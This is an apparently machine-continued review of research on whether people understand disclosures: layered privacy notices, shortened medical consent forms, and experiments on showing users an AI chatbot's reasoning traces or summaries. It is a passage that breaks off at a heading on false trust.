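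To find repeated prompts, Wang and colleagues wrote a program that removed common words from each message, reduced plurals and similar endings, and compared what was left with every earlier message in the conversation. The program scored each pair of messages in three ways and kept the highest score:

- how closely the two strings of characters matched
- the number of different words the messages shared, divided by the number of different words in both together
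- the number of words they shared, divided by the number in the shorter message, then multiplied by 0.85

A score of at least 0.72 counted as a repeat, provided the messages shared two or more words.

This rule can also count a repeat when someone has fully understood the answer. Suppose the woman asks, "Can ibuprofen cause daily headaches?" The words that remain are roughly "ibuprofen", "cause", "daily" and "headache". After reading the answer she writes, "I only take one tablet a day. Can ibuprofen still cause daily headaches?" Her new message contains all four words, so the third measure gives 4/4 × 0.85 = 0.85. The program records a repeat, even though she has added a relevant detail and wants to know whether it changes the answer.

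Requests for clarification were harder to find by matching words, so Wang and colleagues trained a language model to recognise them. They labelled a sample of real messages by hand and added examples written by GPT-5.5. The model separated questions about the subject, such as "what does this term mean", from complaints about the answer, such as "I don't get your answer", and only the complaints counted as a sign of difficulty. It did very well on messages from the same collection that were held back from training, but this definition of difficulty is narrow. If a chatbot tells the woman that she may have a "rebound headache" and she asks what that is, her question may well count as one about the subject, even though a clearer answer would have made it unnecessary.

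Wang and colleagues then related both signs to features of the chatbot's earlier answers, controlling for the topic, the user's goal and which chatbot she was using. Longer answers went with slightly fewer repeated prompts. Each extra word multiplied the odds of a repeat by about 0.997, so the odds were roughly a quarter lower for an answer 100 words longer. This does not show that padding an answer makes it clearer, because the analysis did not control for the number of messages in a conversation, and a user who gets everything in one long answer has fewer chances to repeat herself.

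Length may be a poor predictor because fifty more words could explain what a rebound headache is or add three exceptions that the reader has to keep in mind. Wang and colleagues suggest that length gives room for explanation in some answers and becomes a burden when combined with other demands. In the conversations about finance, for example, long answers were associated with more requests for clarification if they scored as *easy* to read. A readability formula does not measure how many conditions a reader has to connect. A privacy notice written to get a good readability score could have the same problem.

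How often people asked for clarification also varied with what they were trying to do. When they asked about finance to learn something, their odds of asking for clarification were about 2.6 times as high as in other conversations. When they wanted a simple fact, the odds were about a quarter lower. If this pattern holds for disclosures, users should have less trouble with "we keep your chats for 30 days" than with an explanation of how training works. It may not hold, because these conversations were about money and health, not the chatbot itself.

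The two signs of difficulty, repeated prompts and requests for clarification, don't always increase together. In the health conversations, answers with more headings, bullet points and bold text went with more repeated prompts but fewer requests for clarification. Formatting therefore appears to make answers either harder or easier to follow, depending on which sign is used.

### What would have happened otherwise

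The odds of repeating a prompt were about four times as high for Gemini users as for ChatGPT users. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that Gemini's answers are harder to follow, because people chose which chatbot to use. Gemini's users may have had different tasks or habits, and the two interfaces differ. A company would face the same problem if it rewrote its notice about training and the share of users who opted out rose from 7% to 14%. The new wording could have caused the rise, but so could a newspaper story that month or a redesign that made the switch easier to find. To isolate the effect of the wording, the company would have to show the old and new notices to randomly chosen groups of users over the same period.

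Records also can't show what people would have understood if they had read the text. Bakos and colleagues found that 998 or 999 of every 1,000 shoppers never opened the licence, but their data don't show whether those shoppers could have followed it. Malki and colleagues' respondents who thought that opting out undoes past training may never have seen an explanation, or they may have read one and misunderstood it. In the first case the company should put the explanation where people will see it, and in the second it should rewrite the explanation. To find out which is needed, researchers have to give people the explanation and then test them on it.

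## Experiments on shorter, layered and labelled privacy notices

Since at least 2008, researchers have tested privacy notices by giving people different versions of a policy, asking everyone the same questions and counting the correct answers. The results seem to conflict, largely because the experiments differed in what the short version replaced and which facts the questions covered. In one British experiment, a short summary raised scores by more than a third, while in an American one, people with layered notices often did worse than people with the ordinary policy.

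### Facts missing from the top layer

In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested 749 internet users between August and December 2008. They took the policies of six companies, including Disney, Microsoft and IBM, and replaced each company's name with "Acme". Each person saw one policy as ordinary prose, a layered notice, or a report from Privacy Finder, a program that turned machine-readable policies into standard bullet points. Only Microsoft and IBM had layered notices, so the researchers wrote a third for the publisher O'Reilly. People then searched their policy for the answers to four multiple-choice questions.

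One question was whether Acme could use the reader's phone number for telemarketing. People with layered notices took 5.7 minutes on average to answer, compared with 8.2 minutes for ordinary prose. But only 28% answered correctly, versus 39% with prose and 61% with Privacy Finder. Guessing among the three options would have been right about 33% of the time. Privacy Finder probably did best because it was the only format that required companies to state whether they telemarketed.

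Part of this gap depends on how the answers were scored. The options were "yes", "no" and "does not say", and a reader who found nothing about telemarketing could reasonably choose the last. When McDonald and colleagues also accepted that answer, the differences between formats on this question were no longer statistically significant. The change did not have this effect on the other three questions.

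Layered notices can fail when the short layer doesn't describe a link clearly. The researchers asked whether the company provided a link to a form for leaving its email marketing list. O'Reilly's short layer described the link plainly, and 92% of its readers answered correctly, compared with 93% of those given the full prose. Microsoft's short layer also had a link but labelled it only "Web form", so readers had to click to find out what it was for, and only 18% answered correctly.

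McDonald and colleagues concluded that few people went on to the full policy when the summary lacked the answer. They inferred this from participants' wrong answers, but it fits their earlier tests of Privacy Finder, whose users rarely expanded its details. People with layered notices still found them easier to understand, rating them 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 from people with the other formats.

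A British experiment found a similar trade-off even though readers did not have to click to reach the full text. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, put a seven-point summary table at the top of a phone contract and tested 2,442 people. *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports that scores rose by 7.3% on the five questions that the table answered and fell by 6.9% on the three whose answers were only in the text below it. Some readers may have taken the table as a sign that they could stop reading.

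### What the short version replaced

The phone contract experiment was one of six that the Behavioural Insights Team ran for the British government between May and July 2018, with 7,953 participants in total. Five of the experiments measured comprehension with eight multiple-choice questions. Participants knew they would be asked questions and earned roughly 10 pence for each correct answer. In the table below, "no clear change" means that the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

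| Document | What the comparison group saw | Its average score out of 8 | Change in score with other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes shop's terms | A link to the terms | 3.4 | Full terms in a scrolling box: +26%; summary with icons: +34%; summary as questions and answers: +36% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | A summary paragraph and a link | 3.4 | Summary with icons: +7%; notes that appeared as people filled in a form: +9%; summary under seven headings that opened on a click: no clear change (−4%) |
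| Social network's privacy policy | The full text, about 1,900 words | 3.1 | Icons throughout: −8%; examples about a user called Sam, or privacy choices within the text: no clear change |
| Phone contract | The full text, 1,440 words | 4.5 | Half the length, alone or with emojis or a summary table: no clear change |
| Room-booking site's terms | The full text, about 1,000 words | 3.1 | Simpler wording, worked examples or an interactive slider: no clear change |

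The large gains all came from the clothes shop, where the comparison group saw only a link to the terms and very few people clicked it. Showing the full terms in a scrolling box also raised scores there, so much of the gain came from simply putting the terms in front of people. The two summaries raised scores more, and neither lowered scores on the facts it left out, probably because few people would have read the full terms anyway.

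None of nine redesigns clearly raised the overall score when everyone had the full text on the page from the start. These results fit the earlier hypothetical calculation, in which the outcome depended on whether people could ignore the text.

In the sixth experiment, the Behavioural Insights Team measured how many people opened a shop's privacy policy before joining. Only 16% did, even with money on offer for correct answers. Telling people the policy took less than five minutes to read doubled this to about a third, while telling them instead that it was their last chance to read it before signing up raised it to 23%. Bakos and colleagues found such a low rate on real software sites that, even if it doubled, more than 99% of shoppers would still not open the licence.

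People read a short notice more readily when it is already on the screen. In *Bolder is Better*, Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021) asked 2,274 people in Germany to try out a fictitious fitness app and comment on it. They then unexpectedly asked what the app did with their data. The privacy notices, all under 60 words, helped people remember the app's practices when they appeared on the screen by default, especially when the practices were risky. This was closer to ordinary use than the British experiments because nobody expected a test.

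These comparisons also help explain a verdict that seems to count heavily against layering. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), the Behavioural Insights Team's review of earlier research, had listed layers that open on a click among the promising techniques. After the experiments, *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), the team's guide for businesses, reclassified them as having little or no supporting evidence and stated that they had reduced understanding. The reduction was 4.2% and not statistically significant.

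The comparison group in that experiment already had a layered notice, a summary paragraph with a link to the full policy. The version called "layered" hid the summary under seven headings, so people had to click seven times to read what the comparison group could see at once. The result is a mild warning against hiding a summary behind clicks, but it doesn't show that people would have learned more without a summary. In the clothes shop experiment, both successful summaries were top layers with a link to the full terms.

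### Shorter and simpler wording

The Behavioural Insights Team's phone contract experiment tested shortening on its own. Removing repetition and unnecessary words cut the text from 1,440 words to about 700, but the average score barely changed. The shorter contract did make people more confident that they had understood, so it would look like a success if judged by customers' own ratings. The summary table raised their confidence further.

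Simpler wording gave a similar result. The Behavioural Insights Team shortened the words and sentences in the room-booking site's text, lowering its reading level, as measured by a formula, from a graduate's to a 14-year-old's. Average comprehension stayed the same. It rose by 16.9% among the 599 people with no qualifications beyond GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, but the researchers chose to analyse this group after seeing the main results, and the gain vanished when they included people with A-levels, the exams taken at 18. The gain is worth testing for again because plain wording is supposed to help lay users with the least education, among others.

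McDonald and colleagues also found that participants did not answer most accurately after reading the most readable policies. They asked participants whether Acme could share the reader's email address with a company that might use it for marketing. Of those who read Disney's policy in ordinary prose, 76% answered correctly, although it was the longest of the six (6,329 words) and had the worst readability score. Of those who read O'Reilly's, the shortest (928 words) and most readable, only 50% did.

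The question was easier to answer for Disney's policy than for O'Reilly's, though. Disney's policy allowed the sharing, so readers could stop once they found the sentence that said so, while readers of O'Reilly's had to check the whole policy to confirm that it didn't. McDonald and colleagues suggested that in some cases a company's practices affected the answers more than its description of them. They also noted that even O'Reilly's policy was harder to read than experts recommend for the general public, so their study could not show what an easy text would achieve.

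Readability formulas may be a poor guide to good writing. The Behavioural Insights Team's guide describes research on documents about social services in which replacing long words and splitting long sentences did not help readers, but comprehension improved when professional writers rewrote the documents as clearly as they could. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff, summarising a workshop on disclosures, also considered comprehension tests and interviews more reliable than readability scores.

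The experiment in *The Shorter the Better* (Meier, Schäwel and Krämer, 2020) is often cited as evidence that shorter privacy policies inform people better. The researchers asked 305 people, mostly students, to open an account on a new social network. Each person saw a privacy policy of either about 335 or about 2,000 words and could read it or click past it. They then answered nine true-or-false questions, with "I don't know" counted as wrong. The average score was 2.96.

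Meier and colleagues reported that people learned more from the short policy because they spent more time on each word. In their statistical model, they found no direct link between length and knowledge, only an indirect one. Short policies went with more reading time per word (a coefficient of 0.30), which in turn went with more knowledge (0.31). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an overall association of about 0.09, which is small enough to arise by chance among 305 people.

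Time per word is also an awkward measure, because it rises when the text gets shorter even if nobody reads more carefully. Someone who looks at either policy for 20 seconds spends six times as long on each word of the short one. The researchers also did not assign people to read slowly or quickly, so those who read slowly may have learned more because they cared more about privacy. A safer conclusion is that people learned about as much from the short policy in about half the time, an average of 23 seconds instead of 44.

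Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) report the most discouraging result in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*. They used a market research firm to run a survey on risky sexual behaviour and varied its privacy notice. Some versions followed all the usual advice, with clear titles, concrete examples, active sentences and a readable typeface, while others followed some of it or none. The abstract of an earlier draft, posted by Public Citizen, also mentions warning labels, which listed only the practices people would least expect. Neither the usual advice nor the warning labels had more than a slight effect on what people understood, what they expected or how much they revealed.

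The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that Ben-Shahar and Chilton circulated their paper to colleagues before collecting the data to guard against suspicion, because Ben-Shahar was already a known critic of mandated disclosure. The notice told people that the researchers would sell their answers and pass them to insurance companies. Respondents were satisfied with it, and so was a control group that had seen a blank screen. People who had agreed to take a survey may have paid little attention to the notice, in which case better wording was unlikely to help.

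### What readers expect to find

People can pay attention to a privacy notice and still not understand it. In *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension*, Korunovska, Kamleitner and Spiekermann (2020) recruited 214 Facebook users in Austria for a fictitious social network called Coffee Shop. Of these, 175 saw a privacy policy that they could not avoid. It was a small table with ticks showing who owned their data, who could see it, and who could use or sell it. In a separate test, 60 people had rated the format clear and easy to understand.

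Immediately afterwards, participants had to fill in the same table from memory, but they could look back at the original if unsure. Only 53% reproduced it without a mistake. The standard was strict, since one wrong tick counted as failure, but the task was about as easy as a comprehension test can be, and everyone in the sample had passed two attention checks.

On the use and sale of data, 35% of participants whose policy allowed it remembered that it did not, while only 7% of those whose policy did not allow it remembered that it did. Carelessness alone should have produced mistakes equally in both directions, which is roughly what happened when people recalled whether the public could see their data. Korunovska and colleagues suggest that people project their expectations onto the text. The researchers had also told participants beforehand that Coffee Shop had a very clear and transparent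 policy, which may have encouraged trust in the company.

In a Chicago Law School article, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler describe a similar effect with legal wording. They gave 1,441 Americans excerpts from privacy policies about Google's automated analysis of emails and Facebook's facial recognition. Some participants read older wording that courts or critics had thought too vague, and others read newer, explicit wording. Both groups were equally likely to think they had authorised the practices, although many people found these highly intrusive. Readers seem to have relied on what they already believed such companies could do.

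In Ebert and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants remembered risky practices especially well. The wording may explain this. Their intrusive notices stated, for example, that the app recorded through the phone's microphone and kept recording after the user had closed it, which is harder to overlook than a tick in a table. Neither team compared the two kinds of wording directly, so this is only a guess. If wording does have this effect, it would matter for AI companies, because many of their users hold mistaken beliefs about training and deletion. A line reading "Training: on" might not correct those beliefs, while "Deleting this chat will not remove what the model has already learned from it" directly contradicts one of them.

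Prior knowledge also lets people answer some questions without reading the terms. In the clothes shop experiment, people who saw only a link to the terms got 42% of the questions right, although hardly any of them had opened it. They could guess, and most people know roughly how shops handle returns. On the room-booking site, where the full terms were on the page, the comparison group got 39%. The questions were different, so these figures don't show that linking to the terms works better than showing them in full. We can learn little about a notice from a score unless another group has answered the same questions with a different version or with no notice.

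### Privacy labels and scrolling stories

A privacy "nutrition label" sets out a company's data practices in a standard table, as food packaging does for sugar and salt. The Behavioural Insights Team's guide cites two studies in which people understood a policy better from such a label. In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, Méndez and Such (2026) review the wider research and report that people also find facts faster with labels than with long texts, and like labels more. They describe the overall evidence on alternative formats as mixed.

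Méndez and Such then compared two labels with three other formats. Each of their 454 participants explored one real privacy policy as plain text, an interactive label, a label with a link to the full text, an interactive diagram, or "scrollytelling". In scrollytelling, the full policy stays on the left of the screen while scrolling triggers animations on the right that show what the company collects and who receives it. Participants then answered questions about the policy and their experience of reading it.

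Readers found the animated version more engaging and clearer than plain text, and it took them less mental effort. They were also more willing to use it again. Comprehension hardly differed, and where it did, one of the labels scored slightly higher than the animation. A more pleasant policy could still increase comprehension across all users if it persuaded more of them to read it. This study cannot show whether it would, because its participants were there to explore a policy. An animation on the policy page also will not reach people who never open the page.

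Whatever their design, standard labels can require companies to answer questions they would rather leave out, as Privacy Finder did with telemarketing. But companies with identical practices can still get different results. Walmart and O'Reilly had the same opt-out practices in Privacy Finder, but 51% of readers found the opt-out link in Walmart's report and 79% found it in O'Reilly's, which had a second link at the very end.

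### The case for layering

McDonald and colleagues concluded that a layered notice "effectively hides information" unless its top page covers every topic that users care about. Their finding illustrates Nissenbaum's transparency paradox. But covering every such topic is a demanding standard, and supporters of layering can reply that the short notice was never supposed to stand alone. Even Hintze, in *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement*, objects to short notices mainly as replacements for the full text, which a layered notice keeps.

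A top layer also saves time, and a company that already has a full policy can add one cheaply. Readers who are looking for something specific may do worse with a summary that omits it. But few people arrive at a sign-up page with specific questions, and most would otherwise read nothing. The clothes shop experiment is the best evidence here because it compared a summary plus a link with a link alone, which is what many websites still offer.

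The experiments support layering over a bare link, provided that the summary is visible without a click. They don't show that the lower layer helps lay users much. In the price comparison experiment, about 10% of participants opened the full policy, even though they could earn money by finding the answers, and no version of the summary clearly changed that share. A company should therefore expect most people to learn only what is in the top layer, and should choose its contents with that in mind. It should also expect the effect to fade, since FTC staff warn that people can get used to a new disclosure and stop noticing it.

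The woman asking about her headaches would probably learn about the training setting from a line beside the text box. If the fact that staff may read what she types were one click further down, she would be unlikely to learn it, and she might feel well enough informed not to look. A short layer helps her if it includes the facts that would change what she does, in a place where she will see them before she types and in words plain enough to correct what she already believes.

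## Randomised trials of informed consent forms

Most of the privacy experiments used fictitious companies, so participants risked nothing by misunderstanding. Research on medical consent has the advantage that people invited to join a drug trial make a real decision about their own health. Researchers can still assign consent forms at random and ask everyone the same questions, as in the privacy experiments.

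Medical consent could also be improved. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of work from 1961 to 2006 in which about half of patients and research participants understood the risks of their study and only 44% understood that they could withdraw.

### Short forms in real studies

Stunkel, Benson and colleagues (2010), in *Comprehension and Informed Consent*, randomly assigned 138 volunteers for an early-stage drug study to read either Pfizer's standard consent form or a shorter, easier one. Average comprehension was about the same in both groups, and satisfaction was similarly high. To the researchers' surprise, volunteers with a financial motive for joining understood the study better than the rest.

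In 2012, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported a similar result for 111 people joining two early flu vaccine trials. The concise consent forms averaged 63% fewer words. The groups scored the same on one measure of comprehension and a point apart on another, but people given the concise forms tended to feel better informed.

Trials this small can miss a sizeable loss of understanding. If Stunkel and colleagues split their volunteers equally, and about 80% of each group answered a question correctly, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 13 percentage points either way. A short form that confused an extra one in ten readers could easily have looked as good as the long one.

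Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, used a far larger sample within START, an international trial of whether people with HIV should begin treatment at once or wait. They shortened the consent form by about 70%, from 5,927 words to 1,821, by simplifying sentences, removing repetition and using tables and bulleted lists. The reading level fell by only about one school grade, to 9.2, partly because sponsors and ethics committees worried about leaving things out.

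Grady and colleagues assigned whole clinics to one form or the other, so that no staff member would use both and mix up the explanations. Seventy-seven clinics used each form, and 4,229 people completed a questionnaire straight after signing. The main question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early, and the correct answer was by a random method, like flipping a coin.

Of the people given the standard form, 82.0% answered correctly, compared with 80.2% of those given the concise form. After adjusting for differences between clinics, the concise form was 0.75 percentage points better (95% confidence interval from 3.7 worse to 5.2 better). Both groups had a median of 13 correct answers out of 16. They were equally satisfied with the consent process, but fewer people found the concise form too long (10.7%) than the standard form (19.2%).

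### What a non-inferiority trial can conclude

When an ordinary trial finds no difference between two forms, the forms may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. START's consent study was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new version is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, called the margin, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a loss that large. Grady and colleagues set the margin at 7.5 percentage points. The largest loss within their confidence interval was 3.7 points, so the concise form met the non-inferiority standard.

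This doesn't prove that the two forms were equally good, since the interval includes both a small loss and a slightly larger gain. The margin is also a matter of judgement. If the true loss were 7 points, an extra 70 people in every 1,000 would join without understanding that their treatment would be decided by chance, yet the form could still pass in a large enough trial.

The conclusion also applies only to the question about randomisation. The interval for the total score ran from 1.7 questions worse to 1.7 better, so the concise form could have lowered scores by about a tenth of the test. Among Asian participants, those given the concise form scored 1.2 questions lower on average. Grady and colleagues checked several such subgroups, so this difference may be due to chance, but some readers can do worse with a concise form even when the overall average is unchanged.

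A new form can also be no worse than the old one because neither has much effect. At nearly half the START clinics, staff usually spent an hour or more explaining the study. If patients learned mainly from that conversation, cutting 4,000 words from the form could have left their scores unchanged. Even with the conversation, about one in five people joined without understanding that their treatment would be decided at random. Chatbot users have no one to explain the privacy policy to them, so START's result doesn't show that an AI company could cut 70% of the text without harm.

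### A redesigned form, read alone

Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, tested forms without any staff to explain them. They recruited 334 US adults from a national panel, oversampling ethnic minorities and people who had not finished high school. Participants imagined being patients considering a stroke prevention study, read one of three forms online, and answered 14 questions from memory.

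The long form came from a real trial by the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. For the medium form, the researchers and a health literacy firm simplified the wording, put the risks in tables and showed clinic visits on a timeline. They adapted the short form from a summary template drafted by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
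| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Readers who knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Readers who understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Readers who felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form clearly did better than the other two. The short form's lead over the long one was small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the short form did fairly well on risk and randomisation, which people often misunderstand, but 14.5% of them wanted to know more about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of long-form readers.

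More than nine in ten people in every group felt well informed, including readers of the long form, who got a third of the questions wrong. If Emanuel and colleagues had measured only perceived understanding, they would have found no difference between the forms.

The result does not show that 14 pages is the ideal length. The medium form differed from the long one in wording, layout and graphics as well as length, and the trial cannot separate their effects. The medium form was also more than twice as long as START's concise form. Emanuel and colleagues attribute much of the result to plain language, tables and timelines.

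Testing a text on readers can show which parts need rewriting. *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it fit-for-purpose?* compares an original information sheet with a revised one by asking people to find 21 facts and show that they understood them. Of the 55 people given the original sheet, 18 found and understood the trial's aim, compared with 49 of the 61 given the revised sheet. Nearly everyone with the original sheet could find and explain how patients would be assigned to treatments, so rewriting that part could achieve little.

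Patients can also help decide what to cut, despite Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubts about asking the public. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Krishnamurti and Argo asked potential participants which information was most relevant and built a consent form around their answers. The form was 86% shorter, and in a randomised comparison with 118 people with severe asthma, participants understood it just as well.

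### Imagined and real decisions

Ezekiel Emanuel also co-authored the trials by Stunkel and colleagues and by Grady and colleagues, in which better forms did not improve understanding. One obvious difference is that the people in those trials were actually enrolling in a study.

Nishimura and colleagues' review of randomised trials up to 2010 shows the same pattern. It lists 22 tests of improved consent forms. In 15 of these, people considered an imaginary study, and eight of the 15 new forms significantly improved understanding. The other seven tests took place in real studies, and only one of those forms significantly improved understanding. That form changed the choice itself by asking new mothers to opt out of a study instead of opting in.

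Nishimura and colleagues also pooled 11 of the tests and calculated an average gain of 1.73 standard deviations. That would be an enormous gain, but the results varied so much that the average means little. In 15 of the 21 tests with published scores, people given the new form scored no more than six percentage points higher than the comparison group, and in some of those tests they scored the same or lower.

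Trials that use imaginary studies may exaggerate how much a better form helps. Emanuel and colleagues told participants that they would measure comprehension, and put a timer on each page to encourage reading. Real patients may read less carefully. In a real study, however, staff can explain whatever the form fails to convey, which hides the difference between a good form and a bad one. Nishimura and colleagues' figures fit this second explanation, since gains were much larger in trials where no member of the research team was present for either form.

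Like the participants in Emanuel and colleagues' trial, AI users usually have no member of staff to explain what they are reading, so that trial's result is the better guide to how much wording and layout could help people who read a disclosure.

It is less clear that redesign helps the people who need it most. Emanuel and colleagues report that the medium form neither improved nor reduced comprehension among less educated and minority participants. These groups were small; only 125 people in the trial had a high-school education or less.

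### Time and conversation

In START, 86% of participants at clinics that always mailed the consent form before the visit answered the randomisation question correctly, compared with 78% at other clinics. A gap of about six points remained after Grady and colleagues adjusted for education, the clinic's research experience and other factors. But they had not told clinics whether to mail the form, and the clinics that always did so may also have been better at explaining studies. Mailing a form ahead costs little, and a randomised trial could establish whether it improves comprehension.

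The evidence that conversation improves understanding comes from a small number of randomised trials. Flory and Emanuel's 2004 review included too few to determine whether longer discussions helped. Nishimura and colleagues found six, and discussion significantly improved understanding in three. One of these three involved 230 cancer patients who were deciding whether to join a real study. Those who also spoke by telephone with an oncology nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% for the rest.

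Two of the four discussion trials in real studies succeeded, compared with one in seven for forms, though four trials is very few. One of the unsuccessful trials replaced individual counselling with a group discussion, so it may not have given anyone more chance to talk. Nishimura and colleagues' pooled estimate also favours discussion, but the size of the gain is uncertain because they report it as 0.53 standard deviations in their summary and 1.03 in their results section.

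Holly Taylor, a bioethicist at the NIH, led a later trial of two simpler aids, a bulleted fact sheet and a video. The Greenwall Foundation's *Improving Understanding of Clinical Research Studies* describes both as presenting key information in separate chunks of plain language. The trial involved 273 people enrolling in six real studies between 2017 and 2019. In the video, the study's lead researcher talked to an actor playing a participant. According to *Video results in slightly better informed consent, more satisfaction*, the fact sheet did not improve understanding over the standard process, but people who watched the video scored slightly higher and were more satisfied. Viewers could not ask questions themselves, but they may have benefited from hearing someone else ask.

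In a live conversation, staff can also find out what a patient has misunderstood and explain it again. *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* describes a process that continued until people understood. After the second pass, 80% answered every question correctly, and 98% eventually did. The researchers did not compare these results with ordinary consent, and some people may have learned the answers to those questions without understanding much else.

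The trials suggest that shortening a consent form usually causes no loss of comprehension that a questionnaire can detect, and that good rewriting and layout sometimes improve comprehension. Separate evidence supports talking with participants, and most of the evidence that short forms do not reduce comprehension comes from studies where staff were available to talk. A chatbot could discuss its own disclosures with users, but none of these trials tested this.

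### Opening with the key information

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires informed consent to begin with "a concise and focused presentation of the key information" most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. Researchers must also give them an opportunity to discuss the information. The rule covers research that the federal government conducts or supports, and applies to trials that began on or after 21 January 2019.

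The rule leaves researchers to decide which information is key. In 2024, the US health department (HHS) and the FDA published draft guidance recommending that the section be no more than a few pages long and start with the most important points for the particular study. They suggested asking patient groups or prospective participants what those points are. The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, and the FDA had only proposed a matching rule for the research it regulates.

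Researchers have followed the rule unevenly. In *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Gelinas, Morrell and colleagues (2023) examined 102 forms from federally funded trials and identified a key information section in 76. These sections averaged 1.3 pages and had a reading level of grade 9.6, barely easier than the full forms at 10.0. In 28% of cases, the key information was harder to read than the form it introduced. One in five sections left out the main reasons to join, and 14% left out the main reasons not to.

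Forms with a key information section were also 2.7 pages longer on average than forms without one. This doesn't show that the rule lengthened them, because the two groups of forms came from different kinds of trial. But adding a summary to an unchanged form gives people more to read. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which people given a summary and a full form routinely ignored the full form, as readers of layered privacy notices do.

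There is little evidence on whether key information improves comprehension. In *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research*, Niyibizi, Speight and colleagues (2022) asked 753 people online to imagine deciding whether a relative with a brain haemorrhage should join a trial of two standard treatments. With the original key information page, 44% understood that a computer would assign treatments at random, compared with 59% with a simpler, more positive page. The figure was 46% with a third version, which added only a line about costs to the simpler page.

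The extra line may have distracted people, or the difference may be partly chance. In Niyibizi and colleagues' previous experiment, 68% of a different group answered the same question correctly after reading the same form, compared with 44% here. That gap between two groups of online participants is larger than any gap between the forms, though participants were randomly assigned to forms within each experiment, not to the experiments themselves. Everyone in both experiments read a form with a key information page, so the results can inform how to write one but don't show whether to require it.

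The wording of the page made no clear difference to how many people would enrol their relative, but people who understood the trial less were more willing to do so. In the first experiment, 94% of those who answered both questions about the trial wrongly were willing, compared with 65% of those who answered both correctly. Some people may have agreed without reading carefully.

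## Experiments on how much of an AI system's reasoning to show

Because an AI system's answer may be wrong, an explanation of it has to help users decide whether to accept the answer, as well as understand it. Most experiments on such explanations therefore measure how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers call accepting wrong answers overreliance.

Two older experiments suggested that more explanation could backfire. René Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), varied how much students on an online course learned about a grade calculated from their classmates' marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were told how the grade was calculated. Giving them the raw marks as well lowered their trust again. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked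 people to estimate apartment prices using a simple statistical model. Those who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a chatbot's reasoning to show users. The researchers gave 559 US adults ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a chatbot alongside. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw the full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The third saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer, much as commercial chatbots show it. The researchers had picked problems on which the models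 got five out of ten right, so copying every answer would have given a score of five.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Average score people thought they had achieved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the chatbot, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The summaries raised trust in the chatbot without improving anyone's score. This is the experiment's most reliable result because the same model, GPT-5, produced the answers for both groups.

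The lower scores with full traces are harder to interpret. GPT-5 does not reveal its full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. The two models got the same number of these problems right, but they may have made different kinds of mistakes or written in different styles. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers expected the button to encourage people to think for themselves, which makes the lower scores more surprising, but they cannot separate the button's effect from the trace's. The safest conclusion is that one model's long traces, shown this way, lowered people's scores somewhat.

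All three groups overestimated their scores, and the full-trace group did so the most. It scored lower than the answer-only group but gave almost the same estimate, so the traces do not seem to have made people think they had done better. Within each group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). People who described themselves as careful to plan and check their thinking when using AI overestimated slightly more than the rest.

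Participants also described how they had used the chatbot. In the full-trace group, 35% relied on it as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer first, then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

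A reasoning trace can be long because the length helps the model, regardless of its effect on the reader. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), full traces from DeepSeek R1 were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the least comprehensible and most mentally demanding of the formats compared. Fernandes and colleagues' three groups, by contrast, reported about the same workload. A company that asks users whether long traces are tiring may therefore miss how the traces affect their decisions.

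### False trust

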